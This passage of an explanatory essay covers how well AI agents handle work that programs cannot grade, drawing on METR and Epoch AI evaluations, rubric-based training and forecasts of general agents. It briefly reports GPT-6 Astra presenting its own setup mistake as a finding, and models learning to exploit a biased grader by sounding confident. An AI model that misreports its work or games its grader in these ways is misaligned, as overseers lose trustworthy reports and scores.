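
Companies rarely publish accounts of projects that failed, so someone who read only the published accounts would badly overestimate the chance of success. If 20 teams try an ambitious rewrite and each has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, but on average 18 will fail. Anthropic, where Sumner works, also sells the agents he used, which gives it a further reason to publicise good results.

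Accident reports have the opposite bias. News outlets report a deleted database, but nobody reports the commands that did no harm, so the number of known accidents isn't enough to calculate a rate per command or per hour of work.

The accounts also lack a comparison group. Three engineers translating Bun by hand might have introduced fewer than 19 regressions or many more. Sumner did not repeat the project with one reviewer instead of two, or with a weaker model and the same tests. He kept changing the process as problems appeared, which was sensible engineering but makes it impossible to tell how much of the result came from the model, the reviewers, the test suite or his own attention.

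This is less of a problem with OpenAI's data because it includes unsuccessful tasks, but it has no human baseline either. A new employee given a three-hour task would often ask a question before finishing it. By OpenAI's measure, an agent that needed the same help would not count as having succeeded on its own.

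## Work that no program can grade

Agents have become most dependable at code and mathematics, where a program can often check whether the work is good. Companies would also like agents to do work such as choosing a research project, designing a chart or advising a client, but its quality may be disputed, take years to show or depend on knowledge of the company.

### Three different obstacles

Sometimes an agent has no quick way to check its answer while it works. Next year's sales figure is an exact number, but nobody will know it until next year, so an agent that forecasts it can't test a draft and try again. A developer can still train the agent on past years, whose sales figures are known.

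Other work is quick to judge but has no clear score to train on. A designer can see within seconds that a chart is cluttered. But two designers may disagree about which of two good charts is better, and neither could write a program to decide.

A job may also require knowledge that nobody has written down. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which METR gave outside programmers problems from its own code. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results matched METR's time horizons only when compared with the outsiders' times. A task that takes an outsider five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may save an experienced employee much less than five hours.

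These obstacles can occur separately, as the examples in the table show.

| Work | Quick check while working | Clear score for training | Knowledge written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the Django validators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting next year's sales | No | Yes, from past years | Mostly |
| Designing a chart | Yes, if a person looks at it | No | Partly |
| Finding a customer's current address when one of two databases is out of date | Yes, by asking the customer | Yes | No |

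They also affect different parts of the proposal to combine checking, training and scaffolding. Retrying helps little without a check, reinforcement learning needs a score, and a scaffold can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

### Rating philosophical arguments

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

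It isn't obvious how anyone could grade philosophical work, since philosophers have argued for centuries without settling most of their questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. METR (2026) used the dataset in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

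The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts that each defend a position. Experts rated every critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it damages that target, whether its claims are correct, and its overall quality. They did not see who or what had written it. Rating a short example took 5 to 15 minutes. When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the critique, and either could add a new rating if the other had noticed something they had missed.

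One text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. It scored between 0.95 and 1.

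Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model rated examples beforehand made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

The researchers score a model by comparing its ratings with an expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the weights. For a reasonably clear critique, the overall rating counts for half of the total error, centrality multiplied by strength for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and the last two points for a twentieth each. The total ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (the worst possible result). Opus 4's mistakes about strength and correctness alone would add 0.28.

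More capable models generally agreed more closely with the experts. But letting a model reason before rating usually didn't help, although the same kind of reasoning had greatly improved results in mathematics. That experiment used models from 2025, so newer ones may make better use of reasoning.

The test has weaknesses that could inflate a model's score. The long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, while critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could score well by recognising the writing style. Cooper also rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person.

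### Designing evaluations

METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Yet METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Clearing the bar apparently did not require designing a test METR would use, so the models have improved but have not yet replaced the people who do this work.

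Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert has to read each design and decide whether it would reveal anything new.

An earlier evaluation shows that a model can be strong at technical work and weak in judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved in METR's previous evaluations. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such a mistake produces no error message, because an agent can run every step of an experiment correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

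### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee, and a model's score was the share of rubric items its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%.

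The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models, including two newer ones from the same companies. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. People graded the work by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

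A model that scores 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job, because the items it meets may be the easy ones and a single missing item can make the rest worthless. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of the October results if an employee had submitted it.

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when they were clear evidence of its own mistake. Asking it to check its work might not have helped, because the numbers in its report were accurate.

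The weaknesses that Hong found in November would also limit self-correction. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Open-ended work usually takes several drafts because the first one shows its author what is missing. An agent that settles for its first draft misses this benefit, even if it can revise well.

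The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Suppose a scaffold has a model write a report, compare it with an improved version and keep the one it judges better. If the model prefers its original, the scaffold will discard the improvement. Starting a new conversation removed most of GPT-5's bias towards its own code, but it may not help here, because a model that judges reports by poor criteria will probably apply the same criteria in any conversation.

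Some of the lost marks may reflect Epoch's own preferences more than the general quality of the work. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. Another employer might have minded less, but most office jobs involve learning an employer's standards from examples.

Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has removed it from the test. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the average score rise more slowly.

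People who use the models without a rubric can be more impressed by them. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" a general intelligence at computer work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, checks for such errors will find less and less of what is wrong.

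### Training with rubrics and model graders

Developers can turn a rubric into a training signal. A person or a strong model first writes the rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer to a particular question should contain. The model in training writes several answers, and a second model, the grader, marks each item as met or not met for each answer. Ordinary software calculates each answer's score by dividing the weight of the items it met by the total weight of all items. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

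Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 1 to telling the user to call an ambulance, 0.7 to asking about other symptoms and 0.3 to using plain language. A response that meets the first and last items scores 1.3 out of 2, or 65%. The grader only has to answer three fairly simple questions about the response, which no program could have judged as a whole.

Training can still work if the grader makes some random mistakes. If it misjudges one item in ten at random, an answer that meets 80% of its rubric will score 74% on average, and one that meets 60% will score 58%, so the better answer still has the higher average score. Mistakes that always go the same way are more harmful. If the grader tends to accept a confident tone as proof of a good argument, the model will learn to sound confident, and more training will make this worse, as with other ways of exploiting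 a grader.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical and scientific questions. They compared it with training in which a grader gave each answer a single overall rating. On HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, the best version of rubric training scored up to 31% higher in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30% to about 39%. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. Rubrics also reduced the disadvantage of using a small model as the grader.

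The experiment shows that a detailed rubric gives a better training signal than a vague request for a rating. It is weaker evidence that rubrics improve judgment, because HealthBench also scores answers against a list, so the training and the test both reward covering every item. The science questions avoid this problem, but they have known answers.

Adding up rubric items also works poorly when a single fault can invalidate the work. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment could have scored well for its clear report, sensible question and tidy data even though its main finding was false. A rubric can include an item such as "does not mistake a setup flaw for a result", but its author can't list in advance every way an original research project might go wrong. A rubric also can't include knowledge that experts use but can't state.

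### Transfer from checkable work

Rubrics would matter less if skills learned in code and mathematics carried over to other work. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd says this happens "at least a bit". His example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that improved at legal reasoning even though OpenAI did not seem to have trained it for that.

Huan, Li and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Among more than 20 open reasoning models, they found that most of the ones that did well in mathematics improved little in other fields. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, whereas versions trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

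So how well training transfers to other fields depends partly on the method, and the method that leading companies rely on transfers better. However, the tests in other fields mostly had answers that a program or a simple comparison could check. They show that practice in mathematics can help a model answer science questions, but they don't show that it teaches the model to judge which questions are worth asking.

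Transfer was also limited in the Amazon experiment with failing tools. Training on retail tasks helped much less with airline tasks, even though an airline's booking system and a shop's system are much more alike than either is like a research project.

Broader measures show faster progress in fields where results are easy to check, but they don't show how much of that progress spreads to other fields. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

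In the same notes, METR reports that models were no less likely to succeed on the higher-paying jobs in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming work, although price should be a fair guide to how long an engineer would need. METR had no explanation for this. The result suggests that even within programming, the length of a task is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent.

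### Whether continued progress will lead to general agents

Todd expects AI to keep improving at work that is harder to check, though from a lower level. He argues that even business strategy and writing provide some training signal, so training takes longer and needs more computing power but doesn't fail altogether. Extending current trends, he expects a general digital worker, able to do most jobs that people do on a computer, by the early 2030s.

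Todd's own forecasts have been too cautious. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had largely solved it by September 2026. But FrontierMath has checkable answers, so this mistake is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve at other work, which Todd also considers the main uncertainty in his forecast.

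He also argues that AI research has much in common with programming and mathematics, so agents that are good at those could speed up the research that makes later agents good at everything else. This part of his argument doesn't require transfer to happen by itself. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. In its November 2026 timelines update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

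Outsiders have trouble judging that kind of evidence. A METR study published the same month found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the study was heavily redacted. Naam, who argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that such forecasts are far too optimistic, says that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling parts.

The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on how much judgment AI research requires. One of METR's tests is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so success is measured in time. Claude Mythos 5.2 did very well on a version with a limited budget. But METR (2026), while uncertain, considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Researchers also have to decide what to study and whether a surprising result is real, and models did poorly at both in Epoch's tests. The forecast becomes more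 plausible if a company can make up for that by running thousands of cheap experiments and measuring which ones work, but faster experiments will help less if good ideas are scarce.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, expected agents to take about a decade to mature. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the work a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He said his team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there.

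This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because by the formula for long tasks, each extra nine of reliability per step makes the achievable task ten times as long. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, as it recently has on METR's mostly technical tasks, agents gain a nine about every 13 months. Even at that pace, someone who needs 99.9% success on a task that agents now complete 90% of the time would have to wait over two years for the two extra nines. And on work that nobody can score, a developer can't easily tell whether an agent has gained a nine.

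In the same interview, Karpathy said coding agents had been of little use on his latest project because they kept misunderstanding its unusual code. In early 2026, he wrote that he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write most of it, and that they had basically started to work the previous December. This change shows how quickly agents can become useful where a program can test their output and a programmer reads it. It doesn't refute the argument about nines, which concerns the much higher reliability agents would need to work without the programmer.

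Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on several of the reliability studies, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that success on benchmarks doesn't make a system dependable enough for serious use. They say companies learn to use a system safely through gradual experience, which can take many years. Self-driving cars performed impressively in demonstrations long before they carried passengers without a driver. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative evaluations were a welcome change and that the models' results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

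Some parts of reliability, such as consistency, can be tested without knowing the correct answer, which is useful for disputed work. A company can ask an agent five times whether to launch a product. If the agent recommends the launch three times and advises against it twice, the company learns not to rely on any one of the answers, even though it doesn't know which is right. The test is limited, since an agent could also give the same bad advice five times.

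Patel instead attributes the problem to agents' inability to learn on the job. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he argues that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played and couldn't learn from the notes alone, however good they were.

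Patel later added that companies' heavy spending on training for particular skills is a sign that the models lack this ability. A developer could train a model to recognise one kind of cell in one laboratory's microscope images, but every job contains hundreds of small tasks like that, many of them specific to one workplace. People learn them without a separate training programme for each.

This argument is about unwritten knowledge more than missing scores, so better graders would not answer it. But written notes can do more than the saxophone comparison suggests. In the Amazon experiment, notes about failing tools helped a small model more than training did. Those notes worked because somebody already knew which tools could replace one another and could explain it in a few sentences. An agent that has to learn what a particular client will find persuasive, or when a manager's "maybe" means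 no, would first have to work out what to write down.
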